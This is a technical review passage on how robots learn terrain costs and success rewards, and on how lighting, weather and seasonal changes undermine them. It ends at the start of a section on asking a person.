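Maps made from satellite images or aerial lidar may also be out of date by the time the robot drives. Viswanath and colleagues give an example in *Trailblazer* where a dry riverbed looks like a good route in the overhead data, but the robot finds on arrival that it cannot cross. Their system can then update the large map with data from the robot's sensors.

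### Learning from near ground to predict far ground

Robots learned terrain costs while driving long before current image networks existed. In the 2000s, the American research programme Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR) supported much of this work. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example by Kim and colleagues from 2006, in which a wheeled robot grouped the ground by appearance. The robot used places it had driven over as examples of good ground and places where its bumper hit something as examples of bad ground.

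Hadsell and colleagues took a similar approach in *Learning Long-range Vision for Autonomous Off-road Driving* (2009). Their robot trained classifiers as it drove, using image features from a convolutional neural network, one of the first uses of neural networks for this purpose. In near-to-far learning, as the idea is called, labels from nearby ground train a classifier to rate terrain far ahead. This relies on the robot judging nearby ground reliably and on distant ground of the same kind often looking similar.

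Near-to-far learning has an advantage when conditions change because its labels and predictions come from the same few minutes, and so from the same season and usually the same light. It is weaker when the weather makes ground look different at a distance. For example, in the August fog that Smith and colleagues recorded, a classifier trained on dark mud near the robot might not recognise the same mud 30 metres away.

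In the following decade, researchers began using deep networks for inverse reinforcement learning. In *Large-scale Cost Function Learning for Path Planning Using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2017) trained a network to turn lidar data into cost maps that reproduced drivers' preferences. Daylight has little effect on maps made from lidar data, but they still reflect the preferences drivers had on the day of the recording.

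Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, extend near-to-far learning with satellite images. They first place the costs that a vehicle learned while driving onto a satellite image. A statistical model then estimates costs for the rest of the image from ground that looks similar. A planner computes many long routes on this larger map, and a second network trains on these routes to recognise promising directions in the vehicle's camera images. After training, the vehicle no longer needs the satellite image. But if the satellite image shows summer fields and the drive took place in winter, the statistical model attaches winter costs to summer colours.

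### Wild Visual Navigation

Frey and colleagues built Wild Visual Navigation, a system that learns which ground is passable within minutes of arriving at a new site. They tested it on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot. An operator first steers the robot over suitable ground, and the system uses the robot's own computer to learn from this demonstration.

A pretrained image network called DINO-ViT computes features for every pixel of a camera image. The SLIC algorithm divides the image into 100 segments of similar colour, and the system averages the features within each segment. Only a small network that takes these averaged features as input learns in the field. It predicts a score $\tau$ from 0 (impassable) to 1 (fully passable), so a low score means a high cost.

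The training label comes from the difference between the commanded velocity $\bar v$ and the actual velocity $v$, both forwards ($x$) and sideways ($y$):

$$v_{\text{error}} = \tfrac12\left[(\bar v_x - v_x)^2 + (\bar v_y - v_y)^2\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(v_{\text{error}} - v_{\text{thr}})}}.$$

The system smooths the error before converting it to a score. The engineer sets $v_{\text{thr}}$, the error at which the score is 0.5, and $k$, which controls how sharply the score falls. With illustrative settings of $k=30$ and $v_{\text{thr}}=0.1$, if a robot is commanded to move at 1 metre per second and reaches 0.9, the ground scores 0.95. If undergrowth slows the robot to 0.4 metres per second, the score is 0.08.

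Most of each image shows ground the robot has never crossed. Treating all of it as impassable would be too cautious, because much of it resembles the ground the robot has just walked on. The network therefore also learns to compress and reconstruct the features of crossed segments. A small reconstruction error means that a segment looks like crossed ground, which gives it a confidence $c$ close to 1. Training then minimises

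$$(\hat\tau - \tau)^2 \text{ for crossed segments}, \qquad (1-c)\,\hat\tau^2 \text{ for all others},$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the prediction. An uncrossed patch of familiar grass has almost no effect on the result, while a tree trunk gets pushed towards zero.

After 21 seconds of training in a park, the system's predictions were very poor. After two minutes, it correctly marked dirt as passable and a tree as impassable. In a woodland test, an operator steered the robot through grass and loose dirt for two minutes. The robot then reached all eight goals on its own, although the operator had deliberately placed them behind trees. In tall grass, the system marked the ground as passable, while two methods that used only the shape of the terrain detected obstacles.

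In another test, the operator trained the system on a gravel footpath for less than two minutes and then switched learning off. The robot followed the path on three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km, but the operator had to step in where it mistook muddy patches for the path. On one run, which used less cautious settings, the robot headed into very muddy grass that looked similar to the path.

Frey and colleagues also tested how well the learned network transfers between places. They trained it at three sites and compared its predictions with the passable ground a person had marked in images.

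| Trained at | Accuracy on the hillside | Accuracy in the forest | Accuracy on the grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 81.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Forest | 75.9% | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Grassland | 77.5% | 73.2% | 78.2% |

In the forest, the network trained on grassland was nine percentage points less accurate than the one trained in the forest. The sites were within a few kilometres of each other and were recorded on the same day. Frey and colleagues infer that a change of season would cause larger drops, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Local training was not always best, since the network trained on the hillside did better on the grassland than the one trained there.

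The online update might also respond slowly if conditions change during a mission, because each training step draws eight images at random from everything the system has stored during that mission. Suppose the robot walks over dry clay for an hour, with a score of 0.9, and then over wet clay for ten minutes, with a score of 0.3. The old labels then outnumber the new ones six to one. If the features do not distinguish wet clay from dry, the network will move towards the average of all the labels, 0.81, even though the labels for wet clay are correct.

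*Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) extended the system to several cameras. The first version treated everything outside a single camera's view as impassable. The new version can also take features and segments from STEGO, a network that groups pixels by what they show. SLIC groups pixels by colour and texture, and it sometimes merged a fence and the ground into one segment. The new version can also predict a score for each pixel separately. The label is still the velocity error, which Frey and colleagues had already listed as a limitation because it does not capture every way the ground affects the robot.

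### TravSUITE: map inputs and uncertain costs

Triest and colleagues trained TravSUITE on about four hours of expert driving at two sites in all four seasons. Its map covers 100 by 100 metres around the vehicle. Each cell combines the shape of the ground with features from pretrained image networks, including the probabilities of terrain classes such as snow.

The study compared several forms of input by measuring the distance between the planner's route and the expert's, where smaller is better. The first test area was part of the main site but was not in the training data, and the second site was used only for testing.

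| Map input | Main site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| 3D map built up over time | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Overhead map built up over time | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3D map from the current moment only | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 3D map built up over time, without the fill-in task | 1.77 | 1.54 |

Training the network to also fill in hidden parts of the map made the largest difference. The network predicts what the map will look like once the vehicle has driven further and recorded those parts. This requires no human labels, because the later sensor data supply the answer. The choice between a 3D map and an overhead map mattered less. The 3D map had an advantage in one example, where the vehicle had to pass under low branches and the overhead version mistook the trail beneath them for an obstacle.

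For each cell, TravSUITE predicts a probability distribution over possible costs. It reduces this to a single number for the planner by computing the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. At a setting of 0.8 it averages the worst 20%, and at 0 it averages all of them. Suppose one cell has a certain cost of 0.3. Another has an 80% chance of costing 0.1 and a 20% chance of costing 0.9, perhaps because firm and soft snow look alike. The second cell's ordinary average is 0.26, so a planner using averages would choose it. With CVaR at 0.8, its cost is 0.9, and the planner chooses the first cell. TravSUITE raises the setting to be more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and lowers it when the vehicle is barely making progress.

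The vehicle then drove a 1.4 km course in winter, with considerable snow on the ground.

| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravSUITE with adjustable caution | 1 | 0 | 4.5 m/s |
| TravSUITE with average costs | 2 | 2 | 4.8 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula, tuned on the expert driving | 1 | 1 | 5.2 m/s |
| Smaller network without the fill-in task | 4 | 1 | 4.3 m/s |

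Only the more cautious version avoided some traffic cones on the trail, which were absent from the training data. It steered around them into the grass. The versions differed in only a few events on a single course, which is weak evidence for ranking them.

The trial shows that a learned cost map can guide a vehicle through snow. Because the training data included winter, the trial does not show how well a map works in a season absent from that data. The test sets also divide the data by location rather than season, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the costs are less accurate in one season than in another.

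### DGT-Map: costs that depend on direction and vehicle

A slope can be safe to drive down and impossible to drive up. Singh, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *DGT-Map*, therefore predict a separate cost for each of eight directions of travel and for each type of vehicle. Their label compares the distance a vehicle covers, $d$, with the distance $u\,\Delta t$ that it should have covered at its target speed $u$ of 5 metres per second:

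$$L = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{u\,\Delta t - d}{u\,\Delta t}\right)^2\right], \qquad \sigma = \tfrac13.$$

The cost is $1-L$. Ground gets a cost of 0.16 if the vehicle covers 80% of the expected distance, 0.68 if it covers half, and 0.99 if it gets stuck. The label does not depend on acceleration, so bumpiness adds no cost as long as the vehicle keeps its speed.

Singh and colleagues trained and tested the system entirely in simulation. They collected 52,000 patches of terrain from four vehicles, more than half of them from a jeep that could cross ground where the others got stuck. In one test, a truck had to travel between the bottom and top of a hill that had a short, steep route and a long, gentle one. In another, a van had to find the smooth part of a sharp ridge.

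| Cost map | Truck on the hill (20 trials) | Van at the ridge (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| DGT-Map | 80% | 94% |
| Same costs, averaged over all directions | 50% | 90% |
| Same network, trained on one vehicle only | 25% | 28% |
| Costs from slope alone | 80% | 52% |
| Obstacles only, no costs | 50% | 40% |

Direction mattered on the hill but made little difference at the ridge. Sharing data between vehicles helped in both cases, probably because the truck alone had supplied only 2,000 patches.

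None of these tests varied the weather, and Singh and colleagues note that the simulator does not fully reproduce mud or soft soil. Their planner does show how a small error in the predicted cost can affect a route. It turns each predicted cost $C$ into

$$C' = C\,(1 + 150\,C)$$

and multiplies the length of each step by $1 + C'$. At a predicted cost of 0.1, a metre of ground counts as 2.6 metres. At 0.2, it counts as 7.2. If a shadow raised the prediction from 0.1 to 0.2, the planner would accept a detour nearly three times as long to avoid the shaded ground.

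The direction of travel could also matter more in wet weather. A vehicle that can climb a clay slope when it is dry may only be able to drive down it after rain. A map that stores separate costs for each direction could represent this change, but the vehicle would first have to collect labels on the wet slope.

### When snow covers the grass

Suppose the field robot can reach the gate by a 60-metre gravel path or by going straight across 45 metres of rough grass. Its learned summer costs are 1.2 per metre for gravel and 2 for grass. When snow covers both, the path becomes more slippery and its correct cost rises to 2 per metre. The grass also becomes slippery, and the snow hides its ruts, so its correct cost rises to 3.5. All these numbers are invented.

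The summer network's training data contains no images of snow. Suppose the closest thing in that data is pale concrete, so the network assigns every white surface a cost of 1.1.

| Costs used for planning | Path | Across the grass | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer costs, no snow | 72 | 90 | path |
| Correct costs in snow | 120 | 158 | path |
| Summer network, applied to snow | 66 | 50 | grass |
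| After learning on the snowy path | 120 | 90 | grass |
| After learning equally on both | 165 | 124 | grass |

Online learning in snow corrects the general level of the costs but not the choice of route. On the path, the contact label correctly gives a cost of 2, and the network applies this to everything white. If the robot also crosses the grass and measures 3.5, the network predicts the average, 2.75, for both. Both labels are correct, but path and grass now look the same in the camera image. Lidar might still detect tall stalks that stick out of shallow snow. A summer map would preserve the difference between the two surfaces but underestimate the cost of both.

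The kind of contact label also matters. Soft snow may produce less vibration than bare grass, so a label based on vibration would lower the cost just as the grip gets worse. Slip and velocity error should rise in deep snow, because the wheels spin and the robot slows down.

All of these labels can fail on smooth ice. A robot that rolls straight ahead at a steady speed hardly vibrates or slips, and it keeps to its commanded velocity. The lack of grip becomes measurable only when the robot brakes, turns or climbs. At 5 metres per second, a vehicle needs about 2.5 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but nearly 13 metres if it is 0.1. A label recorded at constant speed would be about the same in both cases, because a contact label captures the current state of the ground only as far as the robot's movement tests it.

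### The same route in different seasons

The most direct test would apply one frozen cost function to the same route in different seasons or weather and compare its predictions with new contact measurements each time. No published study appears to have done this.

Boxan and colleagues made suitable recordings by driving a large ground robot along six routes in a Quebec forest between November 2024 and October 2025. The routes range from 300 metres of paved road to 2.2 km of mixed forest road, and two are entirely off-trail. The team visited the site 12 times and recorded 64 km. Average temperatures on those days ranged from −19 to 18 °C, and in March the snow was more than a metre deep.

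The robot carried cameras, lidars and a radar. It also recorded acceleration and rotation 200 times a second, along with wheel speed, power consumption and position. A weather station on the site took a reading every minute. A researcher could use these data to compute vibration and slip for the same stretch of ground at different times of year. Boxan and colleagues used the dataset only to test how well the robot could determine its position and build maps, so their results do not show whether a learned cost is correct.

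Their review of other multi-season datasets suggests that few would work as well. Oxford RobotCar, Boreas and 4Seasons cover longer distances, but on city streets. Two Australian forest datasets, Wild-Places and WildScenes, contain little seasonal change, and the visits in the Finnish dataset FinnForest are too far apart to capture gradual change.

With the Quebec data, a researcher could train a cost function on the summer drives and freeze it. For each stretch of a route, let $\hat c_0$ and $y_0$ be the predicted and the measured cost in summer, and $\hat c_1$ and $y_1$ the same two values on a later visit. The comparison is then between

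$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_0 \quad\text{and}\quad y_1 - y_0.$$

If the prediction changes but the measurement does not, the function is responding to appearance alone, as it might to brown grass. The opposite error occurs when the function fails to detect a real change, such as a thawed mud pit, so its prediction stays the same while the measurement changes.

Boxan and colleagues ran the robot on tracks instead of wheels from January to April, which complicates this comparison. Tracks grip and vibrate differently, so the measured cost would change even on identical ground. Using only the wheeled drives avoids this problem but leaves out the months with the deepest snow. A fully controlled test would use the same vehicle with the same wheels or tracks in every season, and repeat each drive within a season to show how much the measurements vary when the ground has not changed.

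## Methods for making learned rewards more robust

Engineers can reduce these errors before training, during training or while the reward function is in use. Early remedies change the images the function learns from, while later ones try to detect or correct errors as they occur. Researchers have tested most of them on policies or in constant light, so the evidence that they make rewards robust to lighting is often indirect.

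### Fixed lamps and camera settings

The simplest remedy is to keep the light constant. On an indoor bench, an operator can screen the window, leave the same lamps on, and lock the camera's exposure, gain and white balance. A fully inserted plug, for example, then looks nearly the same in every session.

Locking the camera's settings helps only if the lamps are also steady. A locked camera doesn't brighten the rest of the image when a dark gripper enters the view, but it also can't compensate for a drop in room light, as automatic settings mostly did in Cowling's experiment. Locked settings therefore suit a screened bench, while automatic settings are safer in a room with daylight. With either, the robot's hand can still shade the socket.

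If the lighting is kept constant, the training images cover only one kind of light. *RoHIL* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that succeed almost every time at the workstation where they trained but fail when moved a few metres, because the lamps and window light are different there. This example concerns policies, but a success classifier trained at the same workstation would have equally narrow data. Outdoors, the lighting cannot be kept constant.

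### Successes and failures in every light

Where the light will vary, the training recordings should include both successes and failures in each condition. Consider again the hypothetical operator who recorded every seated plug in daylight and every unseated one after dark. The classifier

$$z = 4\,[(1-w)\,u + w\,L]$$

fitted those recordings equally well whatever weight $w$ it gave to the light. Suppose the operator instead records seated and unseated plugs equally often in both lights. With $w = 0.75$, the average cross-entropy loss, which is the usual training loss for classifiers, is now 1.07. With $w = 0$ it is 0.018, so training favours the classifier that ignores the light.

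A few extra recordings have a much weaker effect. If only 5% of the successes but all of the failures were recorded after dark, the loss for $w = 0.75$ is 0.071, not far above 0.018.

The main drawback of collecting frames under several lighting conditions is the operator time it takes. Repeating PAKT's set of about 4,500 frames per task under five conditions would take about 22,500 frames. A programmable lamp would reduce the work, because the operator could park the arm, photograph each placement under all five conditions, and label the five images once.

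The method fails under lighting that nobody recorded. The number of conditions also grows quickly, since five lamp settings and three kinds of window light make 15 combinations. Outdoors, recording all four seasons takes a year, and each season needs new labels because the correct costs change.

### Colour jitter

Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colours of training images but keeps their labels. *RARM* uses it to train the network that compares short video clips. All five frames of a clip get the same random change, so the colours do not flicker. Two clips from the same part of a video get different changes but still count as a match, so the network learns to match clips whose overall colours differ.

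Jitter adds almost no computation to training. The paper does not compare RARM with a version trained without jitter, so how much jitter contributes to the results is unknown.

Like any digital filter, jitter leaves shadows and highlights in place. It can also remove information needed for the task. In Cowling's task, the robot had to pick up a green ball and ignore two red ones. If jitter turned the green ball red but the label stayed "success", a reward function would learn that the ball's colour does not matter.

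### Physically based relighting

Relighting software can move the shadows as well. The method that Jin and colleagues published in 2025 works in three steps:

1. A network estimates the shape and material of everything in the first frame of a video, including how much light each surface reflects and how rough it is.
2. A renderer computes how that frame would look under a new environment map, which is an image of the light arriving from every direction.
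3. A video-generation model applies the new lighting to the remaining frames.

They relit ten of their 200 demonstrations under six lights and added the results to a policy's training data. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm completed the task, with 20 attempts per cell. All the policies also used random image cropping.

| Test light | Pear: cropping only | Pear: with jitter | Pear: with relighting | Nut: cropping only | Nut: with jitter | Nut: with relighting |
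|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side light | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Blue highlight on one region | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Dim | 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 45% | 80% |
| Red | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Blue | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Relighting raised the completion rate from 8.75% to 20%, averaged over all twelve cells. The paper's headline gain of 38.75 percentage points is larger because it gives equal weight to whether the arm reached the object at all. Jitter often helped the arm reach the object but never helped it complete the task. With the pear in dim light, jitter did much worse than cropping alone.

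The six lights used for relighting were estimates of the six test lights. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can train a policy for a light they have already measured, but not how well the policy would work under an unknown light. The relighting also failed to reproduce strong reflections. Under an intense red lamp, the real pear and plate had bright highlights, but the coarse environment map (32 by 16 pixels) produced mostly diffuse light.

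Good estimates of the materials matter. When Jin and colleagues replaced the estimated reflectance with a constant value, the robot completed the nut task in dim light in none of its attempts, down from eight in ten. Relighting is fairly fast, taking about ten minutes for the first frame and 20 seconds for each new version of a 61-frame video.

An engineer could try to make a reward function more robust by relighting labelled successes and near misses and training the function on both. Jin and colleagues did not test this. Someone would have to check the relit near misses, as in tests with relit video.

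### Penalising different rewards for the same state

A consistency loss compares two images of the same state in different lights and penalises any difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(o_i) - f(o_i')\right]^2.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are the two images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score $f$ is the classifier's output before the sigmoid and the threshold. A thresholded reward would not work because it stays at 0 or 1 when the network's weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for adjusting them.

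With the made-up classifier $z = 6x - 3 + 2L$, a bright and a dark image of the same plug differ by 4 in score, which gives a penalty of 16. If training lowers the weight on brightness from 2 to 0.5, the penalty drops to 1. The insertion depth at which the reward begins then ranges only from 0.71 in bright light to 0.87 in the dark, and a fully inserted plug earns the reward in both.

A constant score would also minimize the penalty. Training on the labels discourages this, but if $\lambda$ is large and there are few near misses, the scores of seated and nearly seated plugs may still move closer together. A second term can keep them apart.

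Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, tested a pair of such terms on policies. During training, a simulator made two altered versions of each image. One removed distracting objects and changed the background, and the other moved the object that the robot had to pick up. The policy's loss included

$$\alpha\,D(\pi_o, \pi_{\text{same}}) - \beta\,\min\left[c,\,D(\pi_o, \pi_{\text{moved}})\right],$$

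where $D$ measures how much two distributions of actions differ. The first term penalises different actions when only irrelevant things change. The second rewards different actions when the object moves, up to a limit $c$.

| Training of the π0.5 policy | Success under unfamiliar lighting |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.5% |
| With the sensitivity term only | 33.5% |
| With the invariance term only | 44.6% |
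| With both terms | 51.7% |

None of the altered training images had different lighting, so learning to ignore distractors and backgrounds also helped the policy cope with new light. Each figure is an average over three runs of 128 simulated episodes. The method requires information about which pixels belong to the task. The simulator provided this, but in a real room a segmentation network would have to supply it.

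A reward function would need a slightly different sensitivity term. A policy only has to act differently when the object moves, whereas a reward has to change in the right direction. For a success $o^+$ and a near miss $o^-$ in the same light, a suitable penalty is

$$\max\left[0,\; m - f(o^+) + f(o^-)\right],$$

which disappears once the success scores higher by a margin $m$. There is little direct evidence on consistency losses for robot rewards. The software of Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, includes one that compares a reward model's estimates from different cameras, but they set its weight to zero in the two-camera experiments they report.

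### When the weather changes the task

A consistency loss does harm if the two images need different rewards. Suppose an engineer pairs an image of dry clay, where the correct reward is −1, with an image of the same ground when wet, where it is −5. If the model predicts $a$ for the first and $b$ for the second, training minimises

$$(a+1)^2 + (b+5)^2 + \lambda(a-b)^2.$$

The solution has

$$a - b = \frac{4}{1+2\lambda}.$$

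With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions are −2.33 and −3.67. With $\lambda = 10$, they are −2.90 and −3.10, so the planner treats wet and dry clay almost alike. The robot then avoids dry clay unnecessarily and drives onto wet clay too readily.

In this example, the training loss stays high because the labels and the penalty conflict. If the engineer replaces the real photograph of wet clay with a darkened copy of the dry image, nothing reveals the mistake. The copy keeps the dry image's label of −1, so the model can satisfy both the label and the penalty. The model then gives real wet clay nearly the same reward as dry clay.

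The penalty should therefore apply only to pairs with the same correct reward. Indoors, photographs of a parked arm under different lamps usually qualify. The field robot could use contact measurements to select pairs, such as two crossings of the same ground with similar wheel slip. This filter would still accept a crossing of smooth ice if the robot kept a steady speed.

### RoHIL: relit video with recorded rewards

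RoHIL combines relighting with further policy training. It starts from a policy that learned a task through HIL-SERL, the method PAKT builds on. A robot arm with a wrist camera learned four tasks at one workstation: inserting a memory module, inserting a USB plug, switching a circuit breaker and wiping a table.

Zhang and colleagues relit the recorded video under four new lights. Each recorded step contains the camera image, the action, the reward and a marker for whether the episode ended. Relighting changed only the images, so each step exists in five versions, one original and four relit, all with the same reward.

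The policy then trained for another 15,000 steps on these recordings, without moving the robot. Training only on relit images could make it fail at its original workstation, so Zhang and colleagues added two safeguards:

- **Original recordings.** Half of each training batch comes from human demonstrations, in original and new light. In the other half, 75% of the data are the robot's own recordings in the original light, including its failures, and 25% are relit.
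- **Anchors.** On the demonstrations, one penalty limits how far the network's image features drift from those of the original policy. Another does the same for its average action. Both weaken during training.

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues changed the light to 60% on their own scale, which runs from the original lighting to their strongest change. The scale does not convert to lux. Each figure comes from 60 attempts.

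| Task | RoHIL | HIL-SERL | IBRL | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 100% | 43% | 37% | 30% |
| Insert a USB plug | 100% | 50% | 87% | 38% |
| Wipe a table | 87% | 33% | 43% | 23% |
| Switch a circuit breaker | 83% | 13% | 37% | 40% |

IBRL combines reinforcement learning with a policy that imitates demonstrations, while ACT uses only imitation. On the USB task, glare from the gripper's jaws made the original policy fail. A policy that succeeds in all 60 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 95%, but the gaps between HIL-SERL and the other methods are far too large to be due to chance.

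The rival methods trained only on the original recordings, so this table does not isolate the effect of relighting. A separate test on the USB task, with 30 attempts per result, comes closer to isolating it.

| Training on relit data | Success in original light | Success in changed light |
|---|---|---|
| Without either safeguard | 33% | 57% |
| With anchors only | 50% | 67% |
| With original recordings only | 77% | 67% |
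| With both | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on relit video without the safeguards did about as well in changed light as HIL-SERL had done without relit video, and it succeeded in only a third of attempts in the original light. Most of the benefit came from combining relit video with the safeguards.

Relighting 8,000 steps from one camera took 6.8 hours. At that rate, the 60,000 steps of the memory-module task would take about 51 hours. Another relighting program produced slightly smoother video but took about seven times as long.

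RoHIL makes the policy more robust, but it does not test the reward function. Zhang and colleagues assume that the correct reward is the same at every workstation, which is reasonable for these tasks, and they copy the recorded rewards instead of scoring the relit images. The results therefore do not show whether a success classifier would still work in the new light. The robot would need a classifier that works in that light if it resumed trial-and-error training at the new workstation.

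Copying rewards also copies their errors. Suppose glare made the classifier accept a half-inserted plug during the original training. The relit versions may no longer contain the glare, but they still have the reward of 1, so further training trains the policy to treat a half-inserted plug as success under five lighting conditions instead of one.

An engineer could also test the classifier by running it on the same relit frames and comparing its output with the recorded reward. Each disagreement would suggest that the classifier depends on the light, the recorded reward is wrong, or the relighting changed the visible state of the plug. A person could check the disagreements without using the robot.

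### Withholding reward when confidence is low

A reward model can also give no reward for images that it cannot reliably match to its task. RARM does this with a confidence gate. It divides one successful demonstration into short clips, and a network scores how well the robot's latest clip matches each of them. The robot gets a reward of 1 if its clip matches a later part of the demonstration than any it has reached before and the score for that match is high enough. Otherwise the reward is 0.

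The required score differs between clips, because a distinctive movement produces higher scores than an uneventful one. RARM sets it by comparing the demonstration with itself:

$$m_j = \max_k g(r_j, r_k), \qquad \delta_j = m_j - 0.5.$$

A new clip must score at least $\delta_j$ to count as a match with clip $r_j$.

With the gate, the failed shirt-folding run received half as much reward as the successful one, but without the gate it received about 1.89 times as much. This is a single pair of runs, but training in two simulated tasks also went worse without the gate. It went worse with a very strict gate too, because few clips passed and the robot rarely received a reward.

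The gate might work poorly in new lighting. The comparison that sets the threshold $\delta_j$ uses a single video, usually recorded in one light. Suppose a clip needs a score of 2.5 to earn a reward, and a correct movement scores 2.8 in the original light. If a dimmer lamp lowers that score to 2.3, the robot gets no reward for doing the task correctly. An engineer could set the threshold from demonstrations recorded in several lights, but that would also let more wrong matches through.

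The gate also cannot stop an error that comes with a high score, for example when glare makes a failed fold look like a later part of the demonstration.

Withholding a reward also affects training, because the policy still learns from the zero. In simulated training, *RARM* also subtracts 0.5 at every step and adds a success reward of 5 supplied by the simulator. A robot whose clips never pass the gate because the room is dark therefore gets the same signal as one that makes no progress. Leaving these steps out of the policy's training data would avoid this, but the robot would then learn nothing from working in the dark.

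### VICE: updating the classifier with new failures

VICE is the option in SERL that labels every visited state as a failure. Luo and colleagues compare it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In VICE, the policy produces the states and the classifier is trained to distinguish them from the examples of success.

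If training uses equal numbers of both, the ideal classifier outputs

$$p(e \mid s) = \frac{d(s)}{d(s) + v(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is how common a state is among the success examples and $v(s)$ how common it is among the visited states. Suppose the robot finds that a half-inserted plug in the sun scores well and keeps returning to it. Then $v(s)$ rises while $d(s)$ remains zero, and after refitting the score falls towards zero. The operator does not have to predict this mistake or record examples of it.

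The data also includes real successes labeled as failures. Once the robot's states are distributed like the success examples, the formula gives 0.5 for every state. SERL's reward, $\log p$, is then −0.69, still higher than the reward for failure, but a fixed threshold of 0.85, as in PAKT, would reject every success.

A change in lighting makes this worse. Suppose 10% of the success examples were recorded in the new light, and the robot now works only in that light and seats every plug. The formula gives a seated plug a success probability of $0.1/1.1 = 0.09$, and the reward drops to −2.4. If no success examples were recorded in the new light, the probability tends to zero and the reward falls without limit. VICE therefore needs new success examples whenever the light changes.

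### Test-time updating with VITA

Test-time updating adjusts a model while it scores a video, without any labels. Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, apply it to a model that estimates progress from 0 to 1. A frozen CLIP network turns each frame and the instruction into a vector $z_t$. A small network $f$ with weights $\theta$ then tries to predict one transformed version of this vector from another, which gives the loss

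$$\left\|f(P_K z_t;\, \theta_{t-1}) - P_V z_t\right\|^2.$$

The matrices $P_K$ and $P_V$ come from earlier training. For each frame, the system changes $\theta$ by one small step that reduces this loss, then passes the frame through the updated network and a frozen output layer to estimate progress.

Reducing this loss would not necessarily improve the progress estimates. Ziakas and Russo therefore trained the matrices, the starting weights and the output layer on videos with known progress, so that one update would tend to improve the estimate. The model does not need progress labels for new videos.

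VITA was trained on 2,986 pick-and-place demonstrations by one type of robot in four versions of a toy kitchen. The tests included new surroundings, tasks such as folding and sweeping, and a different robot. VITA did better than an earlier method that prompts a large vision-language model for progress estimates. None of the tests changed only the lighting.

VITA's test-time updates also give the model a memory of earlier frames, so it is unclear how much they help with unfamiliar conditions in general. On videos like those used in training, VITA's estimates had a correlation of 0.782 with frame order. A model with an ordinary memory and no test-time updates reached 0.773, while one without memory reached 0.251. Because the measure is based on frame order in successful videos, a model that only tracked elapsed time would also score well.

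In principle, VITA could adapt to a dim lamp within a few frames, but it could also adapt in the same way to a change that matters for the task. If an outdoor cost map used such updates, steady snowfall might become part of its baseline.

### When a model learns from its own labels

Self-training is a simpler way to update a model than VITA's method. A classifier scores new images, the system stores its decisions as labels, and the classifier then trains on them. This can reinforce the classifier's errors because training treats its decisions as correct, whereas VITA's updates do not treat the model's own progress estimates that way.

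The made-up classifier shows how. In bright light, it gives a half-inserted plug a probability of 0.88. This exceeds the threshold of 0.85, so the image gets the label "success". With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score $z$ is

$$p - y,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ the label. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to this gradient. The wrong label gives $0.88 - 1 = -0.12$, which raises the score further. The correct label would have given +0.88 and lowered it.

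In the dark, the classifier gives a fully inserted plug a success probability of 0.73, so the plug is labeled "failure". The gradient is +0.73, so training lowers a score that was already too low. After many updates, the classifier's predictions may match all its stored labels and still be wrong about both plugs.

Updates to a reward classifier need information from outside the classifier, such as a contact measurement or a person's judgment. Storing only very confident decisions does not keep errors out of the updates, because a shift in brightness can produce confident mistakes. An engineer can also keep a fixed set of hand-labelled images from each lighting condition and reject any update that raises the false positive rate in any condition.

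### Checking images against another sensor

Contact and motion signals can expose errors that lighting causes in an image-based reward. On PAKT's arm, for instance, the system could require both a positive image score and a hand position low enough for the module to be seated.

In the earlier test example, where the classifier accepts 7% of failures under a new lamp and the arm succeeds in 5% of its attempts, 57% of the rewards are false. For the contact check, take the rates of Bedi's joint-motion detector on the simulated peg task, which caught 64.6% of false successes and accepted 81.4% of true ones. If the two checks make independent errors and the system requires both to agree, the false positive rate falls to

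$$0.07 \times 0.354 \approx 0.025.$$

The share of false rewards drops to 37%, but the robot loses nearly a fifth of its correct rewards. A better contact check would improve both figures. A real check could do worse, however, because Bedi's rates are probably too optimistic.

A second camera is a weaker check, because the same lamp lights both views. It can still help when glare or a shadow affects only one of them. Tu and colleagues show that accuracy depends on how the cameras' estimates are combined. In a simulated test of *Robometer*'s reward model, the estimates from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788 with the correct answer. Averaging them with the estimates from the worst camera reduced this to 0.434.

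Their model processes both images together before it estimates progress. In simulation, its error was 41 to 69% lower than that of a model that scored each camera separately and averaged the results. They varied the camera's position but not the lighting. They tested their real-robot model only on recorded successes, so the study does not show whether a second camera helps detect failures.

Online terrain adaptation makes a similar check with contact measurements, but only once the robot has driven onto the ground in question.

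### Asking a person

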